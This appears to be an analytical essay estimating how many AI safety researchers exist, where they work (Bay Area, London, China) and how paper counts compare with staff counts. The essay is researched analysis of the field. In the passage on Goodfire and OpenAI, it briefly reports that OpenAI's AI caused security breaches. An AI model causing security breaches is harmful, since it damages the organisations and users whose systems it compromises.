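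Another part comes from AI tools. The chairs ran every submission through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and found that such text had become more common with each edition, and was especially common in papers by single authors and by repeat first authors. They rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review because the abstract was incomprehensible or the references were blatantly made up. Papers that read as heavily AI-written were much less likely to be accepted, and over 90% of spotlight papers had fewer than a quarter of their passages flagged. Pangram analyzes only writing style, so it can't detect whether AI also ran the experiments.

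Arditi and colleagues didn't try to separate the effect of AI tools from ordinary growth in the field. Single-author papers account for more than a quarter of the increase in submissions since 2024. Without them, submissions would still have grown almost fivefold, from about 130 to about 610. But AI tools also make it easier for small groups to produce papers, so excluding single-author papers doesn't remove the effect of AI. The rise in single-author papers isn't limited to interpretability. A commenter who helps run TMLR, a machine-learning journal, reported a 13-fold increase there in one year.

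Lee and Arcuschin Moreno said in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for the third workshop, that the second had attracted over 600 people. Attendance doesn't directly measure the number of researchers, because many people at a large conference go to workshops outside their own speciality and some authors can't afford the journey. The number of posters on display is even less informative, because the 2026 venue had room for only about 200. The organisers accepted further papers as virtual posters to avoid rejecting good work for lack of space.

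### Why so many more people publish than hold posts

A paper usually takes only a fraction of a year. If 700 first authors each spent two months on their papers, their combined work would equal about 117 FTEs, close to the middle estimate for the field. The two-month figure is hypothetical and the calculation leaves out co-authors, but it shows that counts of 700 first authors and about 120 full-time researchers can both be right.

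The workshop also sets a low bar for the amount of work, though not necessarily for its quality. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) accepted four-page papers as well as nine-page ones, and took an "expansive view" of what counted as advancing the field. The 2024 workshop was open to teaching materials, explanations of difficult concepts and essays on future uses. A student could contribute any of these in a term and then move on to another subject.

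Training programmes bring in many of these short-term authors. According to Wiblin, Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers by the age of 26, and seven of them were working at major AI companies. The others may have gone to universities, non-profits or start-ups, and some were probably still studying. Nanda alone had mentored more people than McAleese counted in any interpretability row of the table, and there is no reason to expect all of them to find full-time posts.

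### A few employers, and one that is growing

By McAleese's labels, Anthropic and Goodfire have 69 of the 122 interpretability FTEs, or 57%. The effective number of employers, calculated with the formula in the previous section, is five for interpretability and about 31 for the whole technical table.

Correcting the labels changes the order of the companies more than their combined share. Anthropic, Goodfire and DeepMind together have 43 of 81 FTEs in the low case (53%) and 90 of 188 in the high case (48%). Goodfire is the largest employer in the low case and Anthropic in the high one. Combining the three companies' low figures with everyone else's high ones gives a share of 30%, and the reverse gives 70%. Anthropic and Goodfire also aren't fully independent. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* (2025) lists Anthropic among its investors.

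Goodfire has grown since McAleese's count. In February 2026 it announced another $150 million of funding at a $1.25 billion valuation and said it was growing quickly. TrueUp, a website that tracks technology jobs, listed 40 employees that June, and the job board Simplify later listed a range of 51 to 200. Updating only Goodfire's row would raise the uncorrected total from 122 to 133 with 40 employees, or to 144 with 51, and Goodfire's share from 24% to 30% or 35%.

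These increases are probably too large. Of the 23 vacancies TrueUp found at Goodfire, at least 13 were in marketing, sales, business operations or human resources, so many of the new staff may not be researchers. Updating only one row also makes the others look smaller than they are. Anthropic also describes its interpretability team as "actively growing" in a job advertisement, but gives no number.

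An acquisition could substantially change the number of researchers counted as working on interpretability. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. OpenAI's leaders had spoken to the company several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire before the 2025 count, Goodfire's 29 FTEs would have been counted in OpenAI's row. McAleese labels that row "LLM safety", so the interpretability total would have fallen from 122 to 93. If the row had been relabelled as interpretability, the total would have risen to 137, because it would also have included the 15 safety staff OpenAI already had.

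## Concentration in the San Francisco Bay Area and London

No published census counts AI safety researchers by city, so the common claim that they cluster in the San Francisco Bay Area and London rests on indirect evidence. McAleese's 2025 table doesn't give cities, but most of its larger organisations have a well-known main office. Sorting the rows by office puts about 43% of the technical FTEs in the Bay Area and 23% in London, Oxford and Cambridge.

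### Sorting the 2025 table by city

This estimate is a new calculation from the table in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, not one of McAleese's own results. It counts all of an organisation's FTEs in the city of its main office. Of the 66 active organisations, the 23 with ten or more FTEs affect the estimate most because they have 439 of the 604 FTEs.

| Area | Organisations with ten or more FTEs | Smaller organisations | FTEs |
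|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | Anthropic 40, METR 31, Goodfire 29, MATS 20, Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, Constellation 18, OpenAI 15, Fund for Alignment Research 15, Transluce 15, Center for Human-Compatible AI 10, Redwood Research 10 | Jacob Steinhardt's group 9, Palisade Research 6, Center for AI Safety 5, Dawn Song's group 5, Meta 5, Alignment Research Center 4, Truthful AI 3 | 260 (43%) |
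| London, Oxford and Cambridge | UK AI Security Institute 50, Google DeepMind 30, Apollo Research 19, David Krueger's group 15, Conjecture 10, London Initiative for Safe AI 10 | Geodesic 4, Aligned AI 2, ARIA 1 | 141 (23%) |
| Elsewhere | David Bau's group (Boston) 12, Algorithmic Alignment Group (MIT) 10, LawZero (Montreal) 10, Sharon Li's group (Madison) 10, Yaodong Yang's group (Beijing) 10 | Eleven groups, companies and individuals, 46 in all | 98 (16%) |
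| No clear main city | Apart Research 30 | 22 organisations and individuals, 75 in all | 105 (17%) |

The location assignments are based on each organisation's generally known address, which is weaker evidence than a staff list. For example, someone who works from home in Denver for a Berkeley non-profit counts as a Bay Area researcher. Some organisations, such as DeepMind and Anthropic, list their offices or vacancies by city, but those lists don't show how many safety researchers work in each city.

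Oxford and Cambridge are grouped with London because the Bay Area also spans several cities and covers about as much ground as the area between the three English ones. The English cities are less of a single community, however, and organisers of events for effective altruists mostly advertise within one city. London alone has 120 FTEs in the table, or 20% of the total.

### How much the split could change

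Several of the largest employers have safety staff in both areas. The table counts DeepMind as a London organisation, but Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that most applicants to its safety team would be most productive in either San Francisco or London. In an earlier advertisement for the team, DeepMind asked for three days a week in an office in San Francisco, Mountain View or London. A reasonable estimate is therefore that each area has 10 to 20 of DeepMind's 30 FTEs.

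Anthropic's *Join our team* page lists separate vacancies for alignment researchers in San Francisco and London. The London office had just over 200 people in April 2026, about 4% of the company's 4,747 employees that June, according to Revelio Labs. Four percent of Anthropic's 40 safety FTEs would be about two people, so ten is a generous upper limit for London. MATS has offices in Berkeley and London, and could have up to half of its 20 FTEs in London.

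The UK AI Security Institute has also opened an office in San Francisco. The range below includes up to ten people there, which is a guess. McAleese's table labels David Krueger's group "Cambridge", but Krueger had by then moved to the University of Montreal, so the low estimate for London leaves the group out. The last row covers Apart Research, whose staff work remotely, and the small organisations without a clear main city.

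| Technical FTEs, 2025 | Bay Area, low | Bay Area, high | London, Oxford and Cambridge, low | London, Oxford and Cambridge, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations with one location | 200 | 200 | 46 | 46 |
| UK AI Security Institute (50) | 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Anthropic (40) | 30 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind (30) | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| MATS (20) | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| David Krueger's group (15) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
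| Remote or no clear city (105) | 0 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| **Total** | **250** | **340** | **96** | **176** |
| **Share of 604** | **41%** | **56%** | **16%** | **29%** |

The Bay Area has the largest share in every case, but a majority only near the top of its range. The combined share of the two areas varies less, because it doesn't depend on how DeepMind's researchers are split between London and San Francisco. It runs from 386 FTEs (64%), if everyone in Krueger's group and the last row lives outside both areas, to 476 (79%).

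Errors in the staff numbers affect the combined share about as much as errors in the cities assigned to them. Using the high figures discussed earlier for Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK institute would add 170 people, nearly all of them in the two areas, and raise the share from 66% to 74%. Leaving out MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for Safe AI, which mainly support other people's research, would instead lower it to 63%.

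Including the missing organisations could lower the estimate of two thirds much further, because most of the university and Chinese groups absent from the table are outside both areas. One of McAleese's readers suggested that the field has 900 to 1,200 people. If everyone missing from the table lived elsewhere, the two areas would have 45% of a field of 900 and 33% of a field of 1,200. That assumption is too strong, since at least eight of the missing people are at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. But the estimate of two thirds covers organisations that an English speaker can easily find, and these are probably more concentrated in the two areas than the field as a whole.

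McAleese's 2022 table can be sorted the same way, leaving out the 80 mostly unaffiliated people, whose cities were not recorded. The Bay Area had 114 of the remaining 197 FTEs (58%), and London, Oxford and Cambridge had 51 (26%). Among organisations with a clear main city, the combined share of these areas fell from 85% in 2022 to 80% in 2025, which the wider search in 2025 could easily explain.

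### Surveys and job listings

Many AI safety researchers have come from effective altruism, a movement whose annual survey records where respondents live. In 2019, 162 respondents lived in the Bay Area and 134 in London. These were 8.8% and 7.3% of those who named a city, or 6.5% and 5.3% of all respondents. Another 44 lived in Oxford and 21 in Cambridge, bringing the total for the three English cities to 199, more than the Bay Area. The Bay Area's lead over London could be due to chance. If the two had equal numbers of effective altruists, random samples of this size would show a gap of 28 or more about one time in ten.

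Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that 6.3% of respondents lived in the Bay Area and 5.6% in London. In Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, London came first at 6.7%, followed by the Bay Area at 5.7%, Washington at 3.8% and New York at 3.3%. Elsey and Moss warn against reading such changes as growth or decline, because a keen local organiser can get many more people in one city to respond.

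The survey covers people who identify with effective altruism, whatever their job. Many of them work on global poverty or animal welfare, and some are students. It also misses safety researchers with no connection to the movement. It is therefore poor evidence of where the researchers are, but it is useful for comparison because it suggests that the jobs are much more concentrated than the people who might want them. About one respondent in eight lived in the Bay Area or London in 2024, while about six in ten of McAleese's technical FTEs belong to organisations with their main office in one of the two.

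Job listings come closer to the estimate from McAleese's table. A forum user who filtered 80,000 Hours' job board by city found 112 roles under AI safety and policy, of which 61 were in San Francisco (54%), 16 in London (14%) and 35 elsewhere or remote (31%). The two cities' combined share, 69%, is close to the table's 66%. The agreement is partly luck, since the listings included policy jobs and came from a single day. Counting listings also favours cities with fast-growing companies, because an organisation that doubles its staff every year will have far more vacancies than a stable university group of the same size.

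A 2026 post, *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, names San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as the cities with most of the talent, and gives honourable mentions to Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge. The post doesn't give numbers, and McAleese's technical table supports only the first three cities. In the table, Washington has one group with three FTEs. Oxford, where the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, has two FTEs, both at Aligned AI. The Boston area has at least 32 and is the third-largest cluster.

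Policy work explains most of the difference. McAleese lists the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in Washington, with 20 non-technical FTEs. In the whole non-technical table, ten organisations in London, Oxford and Cambridge have 146 of the 489 FTEs (30%). Organisations with a clear main office in the Bay Area have about 48 (10%), slightly fewer than the European AI Office in Brussels alone. The Bay Area has a large lead only in technical research. When the two tables are added together, it has about 308 of 1,093 FTEs (28%) and the English cities have about 287 (26%), although some of the British policy figures are too high, as the researcher at the Leverhulme Centre pointed out.

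### How the clusters formed

Researchers are concentrated in these two places partly because the companies are there. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and some safety research requires access to their models. DeepMind has been in London since 2010, and the AI institute that the British government set up in 2023 could recruit from a city that already had a frontier lab. Universities add to both clusters. Groups at Berkeley and Stanford have 44 FTEs in the 2025 table, more than any single company.

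Several non-profits moved to the Bay Area after starting elsewhere, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the charity evaluator GiveWell, which began in New York. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that these two moved to be closer to their funders. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy has its main office in San Francisco. The same commenter thought the Bay Area would still be a good choice for anyone choosing a location from scratch, because it probably has more research on AI capabilities than any other metropolitan area. Funders and AI companies both give organizations a reason to locate there, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the concentration.

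Once a cluster exists, employers open offices in it to reach the people already there. UK AISI's *Announcing our San Francisco office* explains that the British institute wanted an office there to hire more top talent, work closely with its American counterpart and have more contact with other researchers. The decision of a government institute to open an office 8,600 kilometres from London is good evidence that the location matters to recruitment.

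Shared offices bring small organisations and independent researchers together. Constellation and FAR Labs in Berkeley, Mox in San Francisco and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) all rent desks to both. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* describes activities at LISA and FAR Labs. MATS started a weekly series of short talks at LISA, which LISA's staff later took over. Organisations such as Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, also gave talks there on Thursdays. MATS researchers at FAR Labs could go to its events and meet people from outside the programme. MATS also arranged a visit to DeepMind's London offices, where MATS researchers pitched projects to the company's safety staff.

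A remote researcher could have watched most of the talks online, but the visit to DeepMind would have been harder to replace. That visit was possible only because the programme and the company were in the same city. The retrospective describes the programme's own activities and has no comparison group, so it can't show how much the meetings improved anyone's research.

### The expansion in London

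OpenAI was one of two American companies that announced large increases in their London staff in 2026. It had opened its first office outside the United States there in 2023 (OpenAI, 2023), and in February 2026 it said it would make London its largest research hub outside the US. City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* reported that OpenAI had about 30 research staff in the city and would not say how many people it planned to hire. Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026) also reported 30 researchers and gave no hiring target. Both articles cover the same announcement, so they don't confirm each other.

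Being the "largest research hub outside the US" doesn't require many people if the present hub has 30. The description also covers all of OpenAI's research. Tech.eu reported that the London team had contributed to the coding assistant Codex and the model GPT-5.2. The team would also work on safe model development, but OpenAI didn't say how many of the staff would do so. Business Recorder's *OpenAI to make London its biggest research hub outside US* (2026) links the announcement to the British government's campaign to present the country as an "AI superpower", which gave both OpenAI and the government a reason to make the plan sound large.

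By April, OpenAI had secured a permanent office near King's Cross with room for 544 people. It had about 200 staff in London, including people in sales, policy and customer support, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. Constantin (2026) wrote in June, in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, that the office had already opened. But RTÉ took the 2027 date from OpenAI's own announcement, so the office most likely hadn't opened when Constantin wrote.

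Within days, Anthropic announced an office for 800 people in the same part of London. IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026) reported that the company already had more than 200 staff there, 60 of them AI researchers, and was expanding to meet demand from European businesses. That suggests many of the new desks are for sales and support. Eastern Eye noted that DeepMind and Meta were already in the neighbourhood.

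If researchers keep their present share of each company's London staff, full offices would have about 240 researchers at Anthropic and 80 at OpenAI, but far fewer would work on safety. Applying the safety teams' shares of all staff (1.7% at Anthropic and 0.2% at OpenAI) to Anthropic's 600 extra places and OpenAI's 344 gives about 11 more safety researchers, which would add 8% to the 141 FTEs in London, Oxford and Cambridge. With the high estimates of the companies' safety teams, the increase would still be under 30. These figures are rough because London's mix of jobs may differ from the companies' average.

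The expansion could even make hiring harder for London's safety non-profits. Constantin found that AI firms signed for 565,000 square feet of London office space in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025, and argued that the influx was making hiring more expensive for British start-ups. Apollo Research and the UK institute recruit people with similar skills. If a company hires an engineer from one of them to work on products, London has one fewer safety researcher even though it has gained an AI job.

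Companies are also expanding outside the Bay Area and London. In September, Petersen (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces expansion in Cambridge after ex-employee critsizes AI companies* that Anthropic was growing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Google DeepMind also lists an office. Neither company has said how many safety researchers will work there.

### Whether there should be more hubs

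*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* uses "hub" narrowly, to mean a shared office meant to build up AI safety work in its city. The office would give space to new organisations, independent researchers, students and remote employees, and host local events. The post lists Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal as cities with many technology workers and no such office.

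The main argument against this concentration is that it excludes people who can't easily move. A recent graduate can take a job in Berkeley more easily than an experienced engineer with a family and a house in Atlanta, however worried the engineer is about AI. The same applies to people who want to start an organisation. One job hunter wrote on LessWrong that the vast majority of the alignment jobs they found would require moving to the Bay Area or London, which they were not keen to do. Replies mentioned a few employers that were open to remote work, but one of those employers had taken only one fully remote fellow the year before.

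The post also argues that concentration encourages groupthink. It says, without giving examples, that the British and Bay Area communities already have distinct priorities and argue with each other, and that both do better work as a result. The closest measurement is in *EA Survey 2024*, which compared how strongly people in each country favoured long-term causes, including AI risk, over causes such as global health. British respondents favoured long-term causes more than Americans did, but by only about 0.18 on a scale where individuals typically differed from their country's average by about 1. Researchers who care about the same problems can still disagree about how to solve them, so this result doesn't refute the claim about groupthink, but it gives no sign that living in different places makes people think very differently.

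The strongest objection in the post is that working near other researchers makes the work better. If so, a new hub does harm when it attracts people who would otherwise have moved to the Bay Area, Washington or London. Farquhar and Shah, who manage a safety team, make a similar judgement in their advice to applicants, though DeepMind's productive locations are partly just where the rest of the team already works.

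A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a new hub brings in k people who would never have joined the field, and diverts m people who would have moved to an established one. If everyone at the new hub is less productive by a fraction p, it adds to the field's total work when:

k × (1 − p) > m × p

If distance reduces a person's productivity by 20%, one newcomer makes up for four people diverted, but if the reduction is 50%, one newcomer makes up for only one. Nobody has measured p, k or m, but the formula suggests that hubs are most useful in cities whose residents rarely move away for this work, even if distance reduces productivity fairly sharply. The argument about mid-career engineers is therefore stronger than the one about students, who are more likely to have moved anyway.

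The formula leaves out the cost of the office and the time of the people who run it. According to the post, money is the smaller problem, and the larger concern is that anyone able to set up a good hub could be doing something else valuable. A city may also need an office to attract the researchers who would justify opening one. Boston already has enough researchers, with at least 32 technical FTEs in McAleese's table, and a commenter on the post called a hub there "long overdue". Montreal has LawZero's ten and perhaps much of Krueger's group. The same commenter thought Seattle should wait until it had more momentum, and asked whether hubs should come before local demand or follow it.

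## Counts based on published papers, and the spread across countries

Counts of published papers suggest that the organisation lists miss several hundred researchers, many at universities and a good number in China. The number of safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences grew more than 15-fold between 2022 and 2025, while McAleese's technical headcount roughly doubled.

To count the field from published papers, researchers choose a set of papers, decide which are about safety, and count those papers, their authors or the authors' employers. Each choice can leave people out. In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched three databases for keywords, adjusting the searches until about 90% of the results were relevant. They warned that much interesting work appeared only as preprints or on blogs, which such databases cover poorly.

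Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, added papers from 35 chosen laboratories and researchers to an earlier collection, for a total of 1,780. This method includes preprints, but it can easily miss the work of groups that aren't on the list of 35, a weakness it shares with the organisation counts.

Papers with authors from several employers complicate counts by employer. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) divides the credit, so a company with two of a paper's four authors gets half a paper. Without that adjustment, a company would get the same credit for one co-author as for a whole team.

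### The ten-conference study

The largest recent count under a narrow definition comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026), a paper arguing that AI safety research neglects racism against Black people. Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics.

Silva and Oduro counted a paper as safety research if it aimed to prevent misuse, loss of control or catastrophe by aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems. They put research on discrimination and privacy in a separate ethics class, and general work on reliability and explanation in a third. They chose this narrow definition because it matches the one frontier labs use in their safety policies.

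Language models sorted the papers in two stages, using only titles and abstracts. In the first, a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek kept any paper that might be about safety, which left 3,172. In the second, a later version rated how central safety was to each paper. Removing the papers that mentioned safety only in passing left 2,182.

| | 2020 | 2021–22 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | All years |
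|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 6,946 | 16,935 | 10,736 | 14,513 | 20,160 | 69,290 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 126 | 160 | 580 | 1,282 | 2,182 |
| Share | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% | 3.1% |

The figure of 2,182 is therefore the total for six years, and 1,282 is the figure for 2025 alone. (The 126 for 2021 and 2022 is what remains after subtracting the other years.)

The second stage is less reliable. When Silva and Oduro repeated it on a sample with a Google model, that model gave the same label as the original model for 85% of papers, but much of that agreement could have been chance. One of them then read the 34 papers the models had labeled differently and chose the original label for 29. The growth doesn't depend on this stage, since the 3,172 papers from the first stage follow the same upward curve.

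A 2026 post on LessWrong, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, gives similar shares for three of the same conferences: 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025. For 2026 it gives 8.3%, or 999 papers, with one of the three conferences still to come. The post uses almost the same four classes, another DeepSeek model and many of the same papers, so the agreement is limited confirmation of the shares and mostly shows that the sorting is repeatable.

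Both counts leave out workshops, preprints and blog posts, where much of the work by dedicated safety organisations appears. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers Silva and Oduro counted are about AI control, scheming by models, dangerous-capability tests or biological risks, though much of the staff at METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute works on these subjects. Counting conference papers is therefore a poor way to measure the listed organisations' work, but it is more useful for finding people the lists miss.

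### How a wider definition changes the total

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, finds a field many times larger. In 2024, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022. An update a year later, *Still a drop in the bucket*, reported about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. ETO's current table, *AI safety*, covers 2019 to 2024, and its country figures imply a total of about 56,000.

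By contrast, Silva and Oduro found 900 safety papers for 2020 to 2024. ETO's count is higher partly because ETO searches a database of hundreds of millions of articles, while Silva and Oduro covered ten conferences. ETO also uses a definition that it calls very broad. Prominent clusters in its first analysis included algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning, most of which Silva and Oduro would have put in other classes. ETO used a trained model to pick out the articles, and warns that the model sometimes includes irrelevant ones.

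Safety makes up only about 2% of AI research under ETO's broad definition, less than the 3.1% in the narrow count, because ETO measures it against a larger total. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counted about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022. Percentages from these studies can't be compared with each other.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a definition between these two. They filtered papers from twelve conferences by keyword and then with a language model, and found 2,874 papers on safety alone and 609 that mixed safety with ethics. Silva and Oduro sorted 1,882 of the papers labelled safety into their own categories, and classed 27% as safety, 31% as reliability or explanation, and 32% as general machine learning. Some of the papers used safety terms in another sense, as in research on cautious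 learning algorithms.

### Why papers multiply faster than researchers

The LessWrong post reports 48 safety papers for 2022 and 744 for 2025, a 15.5-fold increase. McAleese's technical total rose 2.2-fold over the same years. Part of the gap arises because the conferences accepted about 2.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If safety papers had kept their 2022 share of accepted papers, there would have been about 118 in 2025.

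A larger share of safety papers now comes from researchers outside the safety organisations. The post's analysis searched the full text of each paper for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found links in 150 of 954 papers (16%) in 2026. For all earlier years together, the figures work out at about 450 of 1,330, or a third. The post describes the decline as slight, but the share roughly halved. The search probably missed about a tenth of the links to organisations, too few to explain the decline.

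Some of these outsiders may not have changed what they work on. Silva and Oduro count a paper on tricking an image classifier as reliability research, but a paper on tricking a chatbot as safety research. A specialist in such attacks who switched from image models to language models in 2023 would have entered the safety count that year with the same skills and perhaps the same motives. An organisation count would not have shown the switch.

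Most authors also contribute very little. Of the 20,690 authors in the safety and ethics papers that Roytburg and Miller studied, 78% had only one paper in that set in six years. Many may be students who moved to another subject or colleagues who helped with a single experiment. Others now publish more, like the repeat first authors at the interpretability workshop.

Even papers linked to the safety organisations or their funders increased by about 63% a year, from 5 in 2019 to 150 in 2026. That is roughly two to three and a half times the likely annual growth in headcount, although the rate is very uncertain because it starts from only five papers.

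### From authors to full-time equivalents

Roytburg and Miller's author totals can be roughly converted to FTEs. They found 9,634 authors who wrote only on safety and 3,792 whose work mixed safety and ethics. The calculation below assumes that a third of the authors with one paper were active in any recent year and spent a fifth of their time on safety, and that all the authors with two or more papers were active and spent half their time on it. It halves these shares of time for mixed authors.

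| Authors, 2020–2025 | Number | Active in a recent year | Time on safety | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only, one paper | 8,401 | 1/3 | 20% | 560 |
| Safety only, two or more papers | 1,233 | All | 50% | 616 |
| Mixed, one paper | 1,464 | 1/3 | 10% | 49 |
| Mixed, two or more papers | 2,328 | All | 25% | 582 |
| **Total** | **13,426** | | | **1,807** |

Halving or doubling the shares of time gives a range of about 900 to 3,600. If only 27% of this work meets the narrow definition, the total is about 490, with a range of 250 to 1,000. That is probably too low, because Roytburg and Miller's data lack the 2025 papers from two of the largest conferences, and their keywords missed many papers that Silva and Oduro counted as safety research.

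Estimating from papers avoids some of these guesses. If each of the 1,282 safety papers of 2025 took three to six person-months, they represent about 320 to 640 FTEs. This range includes McAleese's 604, but the two estimates cover mostly different people. If 84% of the work came from outside the safety organisations, as in the 2026 papers, that work would add roughly 270 to 540 FTEs to McAleese's list, for a total of about 870 to 1,140.

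This total is close to the 900 to 1,200 that one of McAleese's readers had suggested on other grounds. Some of the university groups on McAleese's list may also be among the post's outsiders, and counting them twice would make the total too high. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out rejected papers and work that was never submitted to a conference.

Strauss and colleagues provide separate evidence that the missing people are largely academics. They compared papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from five large AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The universities published 795 papers, about 2.1 times the companies' 383. In McAleese's table, all university groups worldwide have about 130 FTEs, only 1.4 times as many as four of those companies. The comparison is rough, because Strauss and colleagues include subjects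 such as bias, and companies don't publish some of their research.

### Shares by country

ETO's three releases appear to show a steep American decline:

| Years covered | Articles | With American authors | With European authors | With Chinese authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 40% | 19% | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 30% | 18% | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | – | 12% |

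The decline is probably not real, at least at that size. The second release implies about 13,500 American articles and the third lists 11,829. But American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the total. A change in ETO's data or classifier is the more likely explanation. Many articles also lack information about where their authors work, which lowers every country's share.

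Comparing countries within one release avoids most of this trouble. In the latest release, China has 57 articles for every 100 American ones, and Britain has 21. Among the most cited articles, the figures are almost the same, at 56 and 19. Chinese output is growing much faster, having risen 365% between 2019 and 2024.

In McAleese's technical table, the organisations with a clear main office add up to about 305 FTEs in the United States, 141 in Britain and 10 in China. That is 46 FTEs in Britain and 3 in China for every 100 in the United States. Britain's ratio is about twice as high as in ETO's article counts, and China's is less than a tenth as high.

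The British surplus may be largely real. The UK AI Security Institute, DeepMind and Apollo Research are all based in Britain, and much of their testing work doesn't become a journal article. The Chinese deficit is harder to explain. A simple test is to assume that the field has 900 or 1,200 people and divide those missing from McAleese's list among countries in proportion to ETO's article counts for the ten leading countries.

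| Technical FTEs | McAleese, 2025 | Field of 900 | Field of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 305 (50%) | 415 (46%) | 527 (44%) |
| Britain | 141 (23%) | 164 (18%) | 187 (16%) |
| China | 10 (2%) | 73 (8%) | 137 (11%) |
| Other countries, or no clear main office | 148 (25%) | 248 (28%) | 349 (29%) |

On these assumptions, the list overstates the combined share of the United States and Britain, which falls from 74% to between 60% and 64%, still a majority. The method may still understate China's share, since ETO omits articles published only in Chinese, but it may also overstate it, because ETO's definition includes so much work that isn't about severe risks.

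### The missing Chinese groups

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, keeps a count closer to the narrow definition. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier model safety, and named 11 research groups that produced a substantial portion of them. The monthly figure was about 36 by June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

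If June 2025 was a typical month, Chinese researchers were producing about 430 such papers a year. If each paper took three to six months of work, that is roughly 110 to 220 FTEs, compared with the 10 at Peking University in McAleese's September 2025 table. Even the lower figure would exceed the combined safety staff McAleese gives for Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

ETO's table shows where some of the others work. Tsinghua University published 588 safety articles between 2019 and 2024 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published 494, which ranked them second and third in the world behind Carnegie Mellon. Tsinghua had the largest number of highly cited articles of any institution. Among companies, Tencent had 162 articles, Alibaba 125 and Baidu 76. None of these five Chinese organizations has a row in McAleese's technical table.

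Government research is also easier to overlook in China, because the researchers don't all work at one institute. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's self-described counterpart to the British and American institutes, but the MATS contractor found that it had no staff of its own. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Beijing and Shanghai had each set up a safety laboratory in 2024, and that at least three government-backed research institutes were among those running safety evaluations. An estimator who looked for an organisation with "AI safety" in its name could therefore miss most of the Chinese staff, though they would find the British staff in one place.

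The papers don't prove that China has hundreds of people who would meet Hilton's stricter rule on motive. After the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concluded that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance, not as a research priority of its own. Tencent's 162 articles could therefore come from engineers who spend most of their time on products. EconoTimes describes the research groups as concentrated at universities, where a professor may lead one safety project among several. An estimate of 110 to 220 FTEs allows for part-time work but not for motive, and Hilton's rule could cut it sharply. The rule would also exclude many of the American academics who are missing from the lists.

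## Checking the totals against training programmes

Training programmes' own figures offer another check on the totals, because people who finish a programme and stay in the field should appear in a count of it. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, three to four times the 604 technical FTEs in McAleese's 2025 table. Both figures can be right only if most fellows don't go straight into full-time posts at the organisations McAleese lists.

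A research fellowship is a short period of research under an experienced mentor. MATS, one of the best known, ran its autumn 2026 programme for ten weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London. It gave each fellow $5,000 a month, housing, meals and travel, and another $8,000 a month for computing. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, the summer programme received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers. It paired about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors.

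Other programmes require much less of their participants. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts programmes by type of work and by how prepared applicants should be. The levels range from introductory courses through first supervised projects to competitive, usually full-time fellowships such as MATS. A commenter on the post also distinguished part-time unpaid programmes from full-time paid ones. A thousand fellows could therefore represent very different amounts of research, depending on which programmes they attended.

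### What MATS alumni do next

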